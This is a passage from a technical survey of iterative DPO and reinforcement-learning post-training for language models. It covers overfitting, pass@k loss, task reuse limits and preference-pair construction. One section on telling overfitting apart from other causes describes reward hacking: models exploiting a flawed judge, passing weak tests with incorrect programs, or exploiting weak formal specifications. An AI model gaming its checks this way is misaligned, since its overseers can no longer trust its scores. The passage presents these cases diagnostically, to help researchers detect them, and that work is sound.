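Third, they trained the model on school mathematics and tested it on competition algebra at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with supervised fine-tuning and with the alternating loop, but rose with DPO. In all three loops, the gap between the easiest and hardest levels grew. Wu and colleagues define this gap as

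$$\frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}$$

and say that DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. A wider gap doesn't prove that. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the gap would grow from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model had improved at both. The accuracy at each level has to be reported separately.

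A fall in variety is a useful warning, because when all 50 answers to a problem are nearly the same, the next round has little left to learn from. It is not overfitting in itself, since a model can find one good method and use it on new tasks too.

### Pass@k and solutions that disappear

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, shows whether the lost variety included any correct solutions. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

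$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. A large k reveals losses that single-attempt accuracy barely registers. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training lowers its success rate to one in 10,000, that chance drops to 2.5%.

Yue and colleagues started the current debate in 2025 when they reported that RLVR often raises pass@1 without raising pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowers pass@k below that of the original model (summarised in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the losses mainly in problems that the original model rarely solved. For such problems, a small group of attempts may contain no correct solution to reinforce. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*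 (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some loss is unavoidable. In its theoretical model, once strategies have specialised in different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

Other researchers disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that presenting problems in a suitable order can extend what a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can produce new abilities by strengthening simple skills that the model then combines. It also cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially on artificial puzzles.

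Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models trained with RLVR, using limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Several appeared to fall behind their original models at large k (many attempts per problem), but none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The token limit also affected the comparison, because cut-off answers counted as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, it cut off 30.6% of one original model's answers but only 12.2% of the trained model's.

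Yang did find losses in two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. One gained 7.6 points at k = 1 and lost 2.0 at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The losses came from only 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained models kept repeating one wrong answer. For example, one of the small models solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts before training. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

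These results suggest that narrowing is real but small, and that it doesn't always occur. In Yang's simulations of one comparison, testing more problems with fewer attempts at each made the loss easier to detect. Tests with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each detected it 88% of the time, compared with 49% for tests with the same total number of attempts split across 1,000 problems.

To detect overfitting, we need to measure pass@k on both training and validation tasks. If pass@k falls on both, the model's solutions have become less varied in general. If it falls only on validation tasks, the model has lost solutions it needed for new tasks, as we would expect from overfitting.

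Bian and colleagues looked for lost solutions by comparing versions of a model from a single training run. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter agent to search for answers to questions that require several facts. They saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every five steps and tested all 100 checkpoints on held-back questions. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, but 4,553 questions, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints. They found similar gaps on WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and mathematics with a code interpreter.

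Bian and colleagues interpret the gap as forgetting, but luck probably accounts for part of it. If each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of solving a question, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of the 100 solved it, even though none could solve it reliably. A fairer comparison would give the final checkpoint 100 attempts at each question and count the questions it solved at least three times. With only four or five rounds, a simpler check is to have the model attempt each validation task several times after every round and list the tasks on which its success rate has fallen sharply.

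### Telling overfitting from other causes

Four other problems can produce a similar decline. To tell the possible causes apart, we need a judge that was not used in training, such as a human reader, a stricter set of program tests or a different model. It should score a sample of both training and held-out attempts. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause acting alone.

| Cause of decline | Training score | Held-out score | Independent judge |
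|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to tasks | Rises | Stalls or falls | Confirms both changes |
| Exploiting a flawed judge | Rises | Rises if the same judge scores it | Finds no improvement, or a decline, on both |
| Longer answers | Rises if the judge favours length; falls if answers hit a limit | Same as training | Finds less or no improvement at equal length |
| Forgetting | Rises or holds steady | Holds steady on practised families; falls on other skills | Confirms both |
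| Unstable training | Falls, often suddenly | Falls | Confirms both falls |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how testing on held-out tasks can miss a decline in performance if the flawed judge used in training also scores the test. The researchers trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another. The training judge's score for the new answers kept rising, to 72%, while an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600.

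The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines under DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. Automatic checks can fail too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the average reward for programs that passed a formal proof check rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of those programs exploited specifications that were too weak to require the intended behaviour.

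The independent judge should also score the model before round one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model may exploit a judge from the start, or raise its score without doing worse at the real task. In both cases the two scores never move in opposite directions, so reading some of the attempts also helps.

Length is easier to check. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot with DPO on either its own responses or those of other models. Its win rate on a standard test was 25.2% with its own responses and 16.4% with the others, but its answers were also about a third longer when it trained on its own. After a correction for length, the win rates were 23.7% and 20.8%, so about two-thirds of the advantage disappeared. Further rounds made the answers longer still. When a program checks the answers, length does harm mainly when they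 reach the token limit and are cut off, so the share of cut-off answers is worth recording.

Forgetting and overfitting are easy to confuse if the only held-out tasks come from unfamiliar families. Validation tasks from the practised families distinguish the two, because forgetting doesn't lower scores on those tasks. A model has forgotten some of another skill if its score on that skill falls below the score it had before training, but not if the score only fails to improve.

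Unstable training lowers scores on both practised and new tasks. This seems to have happened with PPO on ALFWorld, where Xiong and colleagues report that it cut the agent's success rate by 38 points on each of the two test sets, one meant to resemble the training tasks and one meant to differ from them. PPO did raise the WebShop score. Wrong labels in the preference pairs can also lower scores on both kinds of task. Repeated runs help to distinguish the two causes, because instability tends to affect only some runs, whereas a high rate of wrong labels should harm nearly all of them.

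Singh and colleagues' programming results fit the pattern for overfitting, but a model that had learned to pass weak tests with incorrect programs would have produced the same two scores. Running the accepted training programs against stricter tests would show which explanation is right. If most still passed, the model had learned to solve its training problems but had failed to carry that skill over to new ones.

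## How many tasks are enough and how often they can be reused

With reinforcement learning on fresh attempts (RLVR), a set of mathematics problems can work about as well as one 25 times larger if training lasts equally long. Repetition starts to do harm somewhere between 25 and 100 uses of each problem. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent limit for rounds of DPO, but there are reasons to expect it to be lower.

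### An early test with one round

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained a large PaLM 2 model for one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on different numbers of MATH questions. Training on 1,000 questions produced much of the gain that one round can bring. With 4,000, the model scored slightly lower than with 2,000. The researchers attributed this drop to variance between training runs, which they could not measure because repeating the experiment cost too much.

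The number of questions also overstates how many tasks the model learned from. The model wrote at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 questions in the full set, and with rejection sampling it learns nothing from the rest. The experiment also had only one round, so it did not reuse any tasks.

### The same amount of training on fewer tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested reuse by training Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics problems and evaluating them on 500 held-back ones. Every run used the same total number of problems, counting repeats, but the number of different problems varied. For a reuse factor of 25, the researchers drew a random subset one twenty-fifth the size of the total and trained on it 25 times, with the model making new attempts on each pass. Each subset had the same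 mix of easy and hard problems as the full collection.

When each problem was used up to 25 times, the final error rate on new problems did not rise significantly. At 100 uses, the model showed clear signs of overfitting. The full collection held more than 50,000 problems. If each run used about 50,000 problems in total, counting repeats, then 25 uses each means 2,000 different problems and 100 uses each means 500.

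The comparison holds the length of training fixed, which matters to someone with very few tasks. With 500 problems, using each one 25 times takes 12,500 draws, or about 24 updates at the study's batch size of 512. Smaller batches would allow more updates, but they might also change the limit on reuse, and Tan and colleagues used only one batch size.

The runs in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fit the same range. He, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, with 256 tasks per update, so halving the number of different tasks doubled how often each one was used.

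| Different tasks | Average uses of each task | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,500 | 12.5 | 31.2% |
| 10,200 | 25 | 30.9% |
| 5,100 | 50 | 29.8% |
| 2,600 | 100 | 27.9% |

Raising the number of uses per task from 12.5 to 25 lowered the score by 0.3 points, and raising it from 25 to 100 lowered it by another 3.0. The repeats were not exact, because a task could return with a differently configured tool. The drop may not be overfitting, since these scores cover only new tasks.

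### More training on the same tasks

When the task set is fixed, it also matters when further passes stop helping, which can happen much sooner. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model went through the MATH training problems 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success rate on them rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its score on held-back problems stayed at around 72%. This is mild overfitting, because the extra passes neither improved nor visibly harmed single-attempt accuracy on the held-back problems. Training increasingly went into problems the model had nearly mastered, with those it solved in at least seven of eight attempts growing from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight.

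With a smaller set, test scores can stop improving and then fall. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,209 mathematics problems as a comparison for their main experiment. Its test scores stopped improving significantly after about 1,000 steps, when each problem had come up about 106 times. They then began to drop, even though accuracy on the training problems had not yet levelled off.

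The spacing between repeats may matter too. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused the problems that taught the model most. Problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts went into a buffer, which supplied up to three-quarters of each batch. They waited at least ten steps before reusing a problem and reused it at most 15 times.

This raised the models' accuracy faster at first, because they made fewer attempts at problems they could not solve, but accuracy also leveled off sooner. In two of three experiments, ordinary training eventually reached an accuracy about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect overfitting to a small number of problems. However, they ran each setting only once and cite a margin of error of up to two points for such comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance.

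Avoiding reuse altogether also has a drawback. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem the model always solves gives GRPO nothing to learn from, yet training on other problems can make the model fail it later. Their method periodically retests mastered problems with fresh attempts and returns those the model now fails to regular training. With the same number of attempts, accuracy on new problems kept rising over the first 200 steps with this review and levelled off without it.

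*RLoop* (2025) also links what it calls "RL overfitting" to forgetting. It alternates reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the solutions produced during RL, and reports better results than ordinary RLVR, particularly on pass@k. So tasks can be reused a good deal in RLVR, but the model can still overfit.

### Whether to add tasks, attempts or environments

A larger budget can go into more tasks, more attempts at each task or more environments. He and colleagues varied these one at a time and fitted the same formula to each:

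$$L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty, \qquad L = -\log p$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on held-back tasks, so the loss $L$ is 0 when the agent always succeeds. $D$ is the number of tasks, environments or attempts per task. $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes, and $K$ scales the part that more data can remove. Each doubling of $D$ multiplies that part by $2^{-\alpha}$, so it shrinks faster when $\alpha$ is larger.

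For the mathematics agent, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. If the agent succeeds on 28% of new tasks, its loss is 1.27, of which about 0.10 is irreducible by the paper's estimate. Doubling the number of tasks leaves 84% of the remaining 1.17, so the loss falls to 1.08 and the success rate rises to 34.0%. The table shows the same calculation for doubling each of the three, alongside the result of an actual doubling in preliminary runs on the same model and kind of task.

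| Quantity doubled | Exponent | Removable loss left | Predicted success, from 28% | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 75% | 37.4% | 28.1% to 30.4% (64 to 128) |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 84% | 34.0% | 27.9% to 29.8% (2,600 to 5,100) |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 93% | 30.5% | 28.6% to 30.6% (4 to 8) |

The measured gains are all about two points, far below the predictions for environments and tasks. Part of the gap may arise because the formula adds three separate losses, so doubling the tasks does not reduce the loss from having too few environments. But He and colleagues also report that the total loss in their main runs fell about as steeply as the exponents imply, which is hard to reconcile with these success rates. The formula is therefore a poor basis for forecasting a score. He and colleagues claim reliability only for the ranking (environments, then tasks, then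 attempts), which held in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task they tried.

A simpler experiment, which doesn't depend on the formula, supports prioritizing environments. He and colleagues trained software agents on 64 environments, each a code repository with a particular arrangement of tools and tests. The agent fixed 18.0% of the bugs in unfamiliar repositories when all 64 environments came from one repository, and 26.1% when they came from eight repositories with eight arrangements each. New content inside an existing environment, such as a different starting state, improved performance much less.

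He and colleagues also found that adding tasks hardly helped at all when there were few environments. In WebShop and ALFWorld, all tasks share one shop or one simulated world, so training on another thousand shopping requests may help less than the exponent for tasks suggests.

More attempts per task help, but with diminishing returns. In the preliminary runs, success rose from 25.4% with two attempts per task to 30.6% with eight, but only to 31.2% with 32. Tan and colleagues found that 32 attempts still gave the lowest error for a given number of problems, but that fewer attempts per problem worked better when computing power was limited. With a small, fixed set of tasks, eight attempts per task is a reasonable starting point, and more make sense if computing power is plentiful.

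### Different skills need different amounts

The right number of tasks also depends on what the model is supposed to learn. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on requests from ordinary conversations. A separate reward model scored its responses, and each run went through its prompts up to 15 times. The table gives the scores on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval).

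| Chat prompts | Training iterations | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 76.4% | 83.5% | 34.8% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 78.6% | 80.5% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 | 60 | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

A thousand prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and all of it in programming. The tests had 500 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems, so the differences in these scores beyond a thousand prompts could be due to chance. Conversation scores kept rising with more prompts, with no sign of levelling off.

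Yin and colleagues point out that the models trained on larger sets also received more training. The model with 5,000 prompts had four times as many iterations as the one with 1,000, so we can't tell how much of its lead in conversation came from the additional prompts. Training on the 1,000 prompts for 60 iterations would have separated the effect of more prompts from that of more training, but would have used each prompt about 60 times.

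Surprisingly, training on chat prompts alone also improved the model's mathematics. It scored 79.2% on MATH500, barely less than the 79.8% the same model scored when trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with an automatic check. The model apparently had most of the mathematical skill already, and many kinds of training could bring it out. When the starting model already has most of a skill, a small task set will look sufficient.

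### Training on a single example

Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, and repeated the experiment with different problems. One describes how the wind's pressure on a sail depends on the sail's area and the wind speed, and asks for a speed. Each batch contained 128 copies of the chosen problem, and the model wrote eight solutions to each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. Training on another problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 35.7% after training on that one problem, compared with 35.9% after training on the 1,209 problems and 36.7% after training on the 7,500 in MATH.

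The model learned to solve its one problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Some learning signal can remain at near-perfect accuracy because the model makes so many attempts. If it succeeds 99% of the time, about ten of the 128 groups in a step still contain a failure, and GRPO can use those groups to update the model.

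Overfitting to the sail problem appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or more than a million attempts. The model's solutions to that problem turned into long, unintelligible text in several languages with the correct working mixed in, but its solutions to test problems remained readable and accurate.

Several findings weaken this apparent evidence against a minimum number of tasks. Some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with no reward for correct answers, only a term that encourages varied output, and its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, to 63.4%. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning to solve the training problem. The base model could also nearly solve the sail problem before training. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% gave 12.7, which is more accurate than the dataset's listed answer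 of 12.8.

The choice of model also matters. Baroian and Berger trained a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size on the same 32 problems at every step, and it did at least as well as with 13,000 problems. They regard this as a false signal, citing earlier findings that Qwen2.5 models improve even when rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models don't. They therefore discarded their Qwen2.5-Math tests and used other models for their main results. But Wang and colleagues report substantial gains for a Llama model trained on one example, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't be the whole explanation.

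*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, train on two problems at a time, one that the model rarely solves and one that it rarely fails. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way reached a pass@8 of 22.2% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 16.8% when the two problems were chosen by a more common method. But the hard problem came from AIME 2025 itself, which has only 30 problems. Unless the test excluded that problem, learning to solve it could account for up to 3.3 of the 5.4 points gained.

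One-example training seems to work by bringing out abilities the model already had, so its results are weak evidence about tasks that require new knowledge, such as how a particular website responds to each click. For someone with a small set of agent tasks, the experiments with thousands of tasks are better evidence, especially those that trained agents.

### Why rounds of DPO may tolerate less reuse

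The declines among DPO-trained agents suggest that not every method can use a task 25 times without harm. Song and colleagues' ALFWorld agent did best after a single round. With three epochs per round, an agent has used each task only three times after one round and 15 times after five. Rounds of DPO differ from RLVR in several ways that could lower the limit.

In RLVR, the model makes new attempts each time a task returns, but the pairs in a round of DPO stay fixed, so a second epoch repeats the same text as well as the same task. The expert trajectories in the agent experiments also stayed the same across rounds. Singh and colleagues note that sampling only once per round means training large models takes much less compute.

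With a small set of tasks, repeated training on the same few attempts is probably a bigger problem than the age of those attempts. A round with 2,000 pairs, in batches of 64 for three epochs, takes only 94 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no drop in performance when they refreshed the sampling model every 100 updates, though they used a far larger set of problems.

The two methods also treat failures differently. GRPO gives a failure more weight when it is rare. Pang, Li and colleagues calculate in *Beyond Variance* that if one attempt in eight fails, it gets a weight of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. Once all eight succeed, every weight is zero, so the task has no effect on training until the model fails it again.

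Within a round, DPO keeps training against a mistake even after the model has stopped making it. Its pairs are built at the start of the round, and every epoch keeps lowering the probability of the rejected attempts, though more and more weakly. The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen attempt also becomes less likely, so this extra training could harm the model without showing up in the loss. GRPO gives rare failures heavy weight, so a single wrongly marked attempt can dominate the update for its task.

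Finally, the RLVR experiments updated the model in small steps and checked the result often. Tan and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues all used a learning rate of one millionth and a clipping limit of 0.2, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% from what it was when the model wrote the attempt. The next batch of attempts shows whether the change helped. In rounds of DPO, beta restrains the model more gradually, and a harmful change goes unnoticed until the next round or validation test. This difference is partly a matter of convention, since DPO can also use a low learning rate and short rounds.

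These explanations are plausible, but the existing comparisons don't settle the matter:

- Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO with frequent refreshes matched GRPO, but they had far too many problems to test scarcity.
- Chaudhry used only 73 tasks but compared GRPO with rejection sampling, not DPO.
- Song and colleagues compared rounds of DPO with PPO on the same few thousand agent tasks. On ALFWorld, PPO made the agent much worse, while one round of DPO improved it.

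The last result is the closest to a direct test, and it favours DPO, but the researchers did not vary the number of tasks, so it probably reflects PPO's instability more than PPO's tolerance for reuse. No published study appears to compare GRPO with repeated rounds of DPO on the same few hundred or few thousand tasks. Anyone running rounds of DPO should therefore check validation scores after each round to find the limit, rather than assume that each task can be used safely 25 times.

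## Building preference pairs from a fixed set of tasks

As a model makes fewer mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, each round produces fewer preference pairs. The remaining pairs become less typical of the tasks as a whole, and their chosen and rejected answers may grow more alike. Changing how the pairs are built can ease these problems, but only some changes give the model anything new to learn from.

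### How the supply of pairs shrinks

Suppose an agent has 1,500 training tasks, each with an expert solution. It attempts every task once per round, as in Song and colleagues' loop. In this example, only a failed attempt produces a preference pair. The last column of the table uses Song and colleagues' settings of three epochs and batches of 32 pairs.

| Success on training tasks | Pairs | Weight updates in the round |
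|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 56 |
| 80% | 300 | 28 |
| 95% | 75 | 7 |

The number of pairs depends on the agent's success on the training tasks, which may well be higher than its success on test tasks because it has already learned to imitate the expert on the training tasks. This number shrinks more slowly with partial credit, since any attempt that scores below the expert's still gives a pair.

Without expert solutions, a task gives a pair only if the model's own attempts include both a success and a failure. Suppose the model makes $k$ independent attempts, each with a chance $p$ of success. All of them succeed with probability $p^k$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case the result is mixed, so

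$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success, $p$ | One attempt and an expert solution | 8 own attempts | 30 own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

For the model's own attempts, the formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. A task the model solves 5% of the time is therefore as poor a source of pairs as one it solves 95% of the time.

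Using the average success rate as $p$ overstates the number of pairs unless every task is equally hard. For example, if the model always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half, the average is 50%, but no task has both successful and failed attempts to pair.

### What the remaining pairs contain

When pairs become scarce, three kinds of task supply a growing share of them.

**Very hard tasks.** Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of solving each of 1,440 tasks and a 25% chance of solving each of the other 60. It succeeds 95% of the time overall and produces about 74 pairs per round. About 45 of those pairs come from the 60 hard tasks, so 4% of the tasks produce 61% of the pairs. In the next round, the pairs come mostly from the same tasks again.

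**Tasks with faulty checks.** In *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a 34-billion-parameter model to judge whether an agent had completed its tasks, and compared 100 of its verdicts with a human's. The judge wrongly failed one of 36 successful attempts and correctly failed 49 of 64 unsuccessful ones, so 2% of the attempts it failed were actually successes. If its error rates stayed the same while the agent's success rate rose to 95%, that share would be about 40%. This figure is only an illustration, because it rests on a single misjudged success. But in general, as real failures become rarer, false ones make up more of the attempts marked as failures, and each false one teaches the model being trained to avoid a correct solution.

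A wrong answer key can do the same. The key to the sail problem is slightly inaccurate, so an attempt that matched its error would become the chosen response in a preference pair.

**Chance failures.** A model that solves a task 98% of the time already prefers the right approach, so its occasional failure is weak evidence of what it needs to learn. Xiong and colleagues avoid most such failures by generating the agent's attempts at temperature 0, where it always takes its most probable action. But repeated attempts at the same task then all come out the same, so they add nothing.

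### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

The effect of a pair on the weights depends on how much its two answers differ. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. If the two answers are nearly identical, the two terms in square brackets nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing.

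Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, looked for this effect in chatbots that score their own answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini rate the pairs. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The researchers argue that the gradient then vanishes and training collapses. But the model's win rate on the chatbot test AlpacaEval 2.0 rose every round, from 11.0% after the first to 19.7% after the fourth. A vanishing gradient, like saturation, would make scores level off rather than fall.

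Their remedy widens the score gap between chosen and rejected answers by improving the former and worsening the latter. For the rejected answer, they also sample from the initial model and use its worst answer if it scores below the current model's worst. They then train a temporary "future" model on the resulting pairs and use its best answer as the chosen one if it beats the current model's best. Finally, they discard the temporary model and train the current one on the improved pairs.

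Two such rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones, but they reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary rounds. Four rounds that changed only the rejected answers reached 29.1%. After a correction for length, the win rates are 27.9% for the two rounds, 19.9% for the ordinary rounds and 25.7% for changing only the rejected answers, so old rejected answers still account for most of the improvement.

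The experiment used 5,000 new prompts in every round, so it doesn't show how the method would work on a fixed set of tasks. It does show that scores can decline without repetition. In the same comparison, a rejection-sampling loop peaked at 7.3% after two rounds and fell to 5.6% after four, although no prompt was repeated.

Similar answers cause a second problem, because when two answers are about equally good, the label on the pair is close to a coin toss. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, soften the labels to allow for this. The model writes five answers to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst by its own ranking. The previous round's model ranks the same answers. The agreement $C$ is the share of comparisons between two answers on which the two models agree, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimizes

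$$C\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term is the loss for the same pair with its labels swapped, so low agreement weakens the push towards the chosen answer. Because $C$ is an average, it softens every label equally, however doubtful the pair is.

The researchers tested models on five sets of questions in science, common sense and school mathematics. With ordinary self-labelling, Llama 2's average score fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while with CREAM it reached 50.5%. Llama 3 scored 80.7% with ordinary self-labelling and 83.4% with CREAM. A variant with a hand-tuned constant in place of $C$ scored 50.0% with Llama 2 and 81.3% with Llama 3. So for Llama 2, softening the labels produced nearly all the benefit, and measuring the agreement added little.

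High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. By the end, successive versions of Llama 3 agreed on 92% of comparisons, but the models' accuracy in ranking answers was still no higher than 70%. CREAM addresses unreliable labels, so it is less useful in a loop with a reliable automatic check.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rejected answers fixed and renews the chosen ones. The rejected answers are chatbot replies that real users complained about. In each round, the current model generates a new reply from the conversation, including the complaint, and this reply becomes the chosen answer without any check that it is better than the rejected one. Every round uses the same conversations, about 4,000 or 11,000 depending on the experiment, so this is the closest of the three studies to training on a fixed set of tasks.

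In a five-round test, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 52.5 by round four, then fell to 51.2 in round five. Two other training loops did best after their first round: ordinary iterative DPO, in which the current model writes both answers, and SPIN, which uses fixed good answers as chosen and the model's new attempts as rejected.

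SPIN has the same structure as the agent loops with expert trajectories, but its poor result may not apply to them. In the 4,000-conversation experiment, SPIN lowered the model's score from 48.7 to 42.9 in a single round, too soon for repetition to be the cause. Its chosen answers were an older chatbot's replies that had satisfied users, and the model being trained may already have been writing better ones. The quality of the chosen answers compared with the model's own may matter more than their novelty.

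### Where the chosen answers come from

Song and colleagues also tested self-generated pairs on WebShop, without expert trajectories. The Llama 2 chat model scored 17.9 before this training. Rounds of DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered the score to 12.5. Supervised fine-tuning on its successful attempts raised it to 48.4, and adding DPO after that raised it to 51.2. The loop with expert trajectories reached 67.4.

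A weak starting model can't fully explain the drop to 12.5, because Pang and colleagues' model started at 12.5% on competition mathematics and improved. In that experiment, every chosen attempt had reached the right answer. With WebShop's partial credit, an attempt that scores 0.2 can be chosen over one that scores 0.1, and the model then learns to prefer one bad purchase to another. Requiring a minimum score for the chosen attempt would avoid such pairs but would leave fewer pairs for training.

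Expert solutions are most valuable on tasks that the model never solves. If all $k$ attempts fail, the model's own attempts give no pair, but an expert solution does. This happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, or on 66% of tasks at $p = 0.05$ and $k = 8$. Such tasks become rarer as the model improves, and the expert solution to each task is the same text in every round. A reasonable compromise is to use the model's own correct attempt when there is one and the expert solution otherwise, although these experiments don't test that mixture.

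### Whole trajectories or single steps

A pair of whole trajectories shows that one attempt was better but not which action made the difference. In a step-level pair, both attempts start from the same point, so they differ only in what follows.

The difficulty is judging a single step. Song and colleagues let the agent follow the expert up to some point, had it choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. A good action followed by a later blunder therefore looks bad. With the default settings, training on these pairs destroyed the agent's ability to shop:

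| WebShop training pairs | Learning rate | Beta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | 1e-7 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Lowering the learning rate tenfold and raising beta prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over imitation. Song and colleagues suspect that inaccurate estimates of each action's quality caused the instability.

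Xiong and colleagues estimated each action's value more accurately by having the imitation-trained agent complete the task five times from that point and averaging the final rewards. They kept a pair only if the expert action's estimated value exceeded the agent's by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ended with a lower reward. The threshold was 0.5 for ALFWorld, 0.1 for database queries and 0.01 for WebShop.

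A high threshold is necessary on ALFWorld because its reward is pass-or-fail. The average of five such results has a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 0.32. A gap of 0.5 is about 1.6 standard errors, so a threshold of 0.5 removes many chance differences but not all. On WebShop, Xiong and colleagues found that the order within their pairs matched a separate scoring rule for each page of the site in up to 82% of cases.

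Leaving out the step-level pairs lowered the best scores from 71.3 to 66.4 on WebShop, from 61.3 to 58.0 on database queries and from 74.7 to 70.2 on ALFWorld. Leaving out the whole-trajectory pairs instead lowered them by only 1.1 to 2.3 points. The test sets are small, but removing the step-level pairs did more harm on all three. Training took about three times as long as with Song and colleagues' method. A separate model trained to predict the step rewards reduces the training time of later runs, but it brought the WebShop score to only 68.9.

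Step-level pairs add less data than the number of steps per task would suggest. Suppose each of 1,500 tasks takes five steps, any wrong step ruins the attempt, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time. It then goes wrong at about 1% of steps. Trying one action at each of the 7,500 points along the expert trajectories reveals about 77 mistakes, compared with 75 from one full attempt per task. However, the step-level method locates each mistake precisely, and trying a single action takes much less compute than a whole attempt.

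*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preference pairs without carrying out the model's proposed actions, so it needs neither a working environment nor a reward. At each point in an expert trajectory, the current model proposes four next actions. The method removes invalid actions and any that match the expert's. It then uses the expert's action as the chosen one and the most probable remaining proposal as the rejected one. If none remain, it skips that point for the round.

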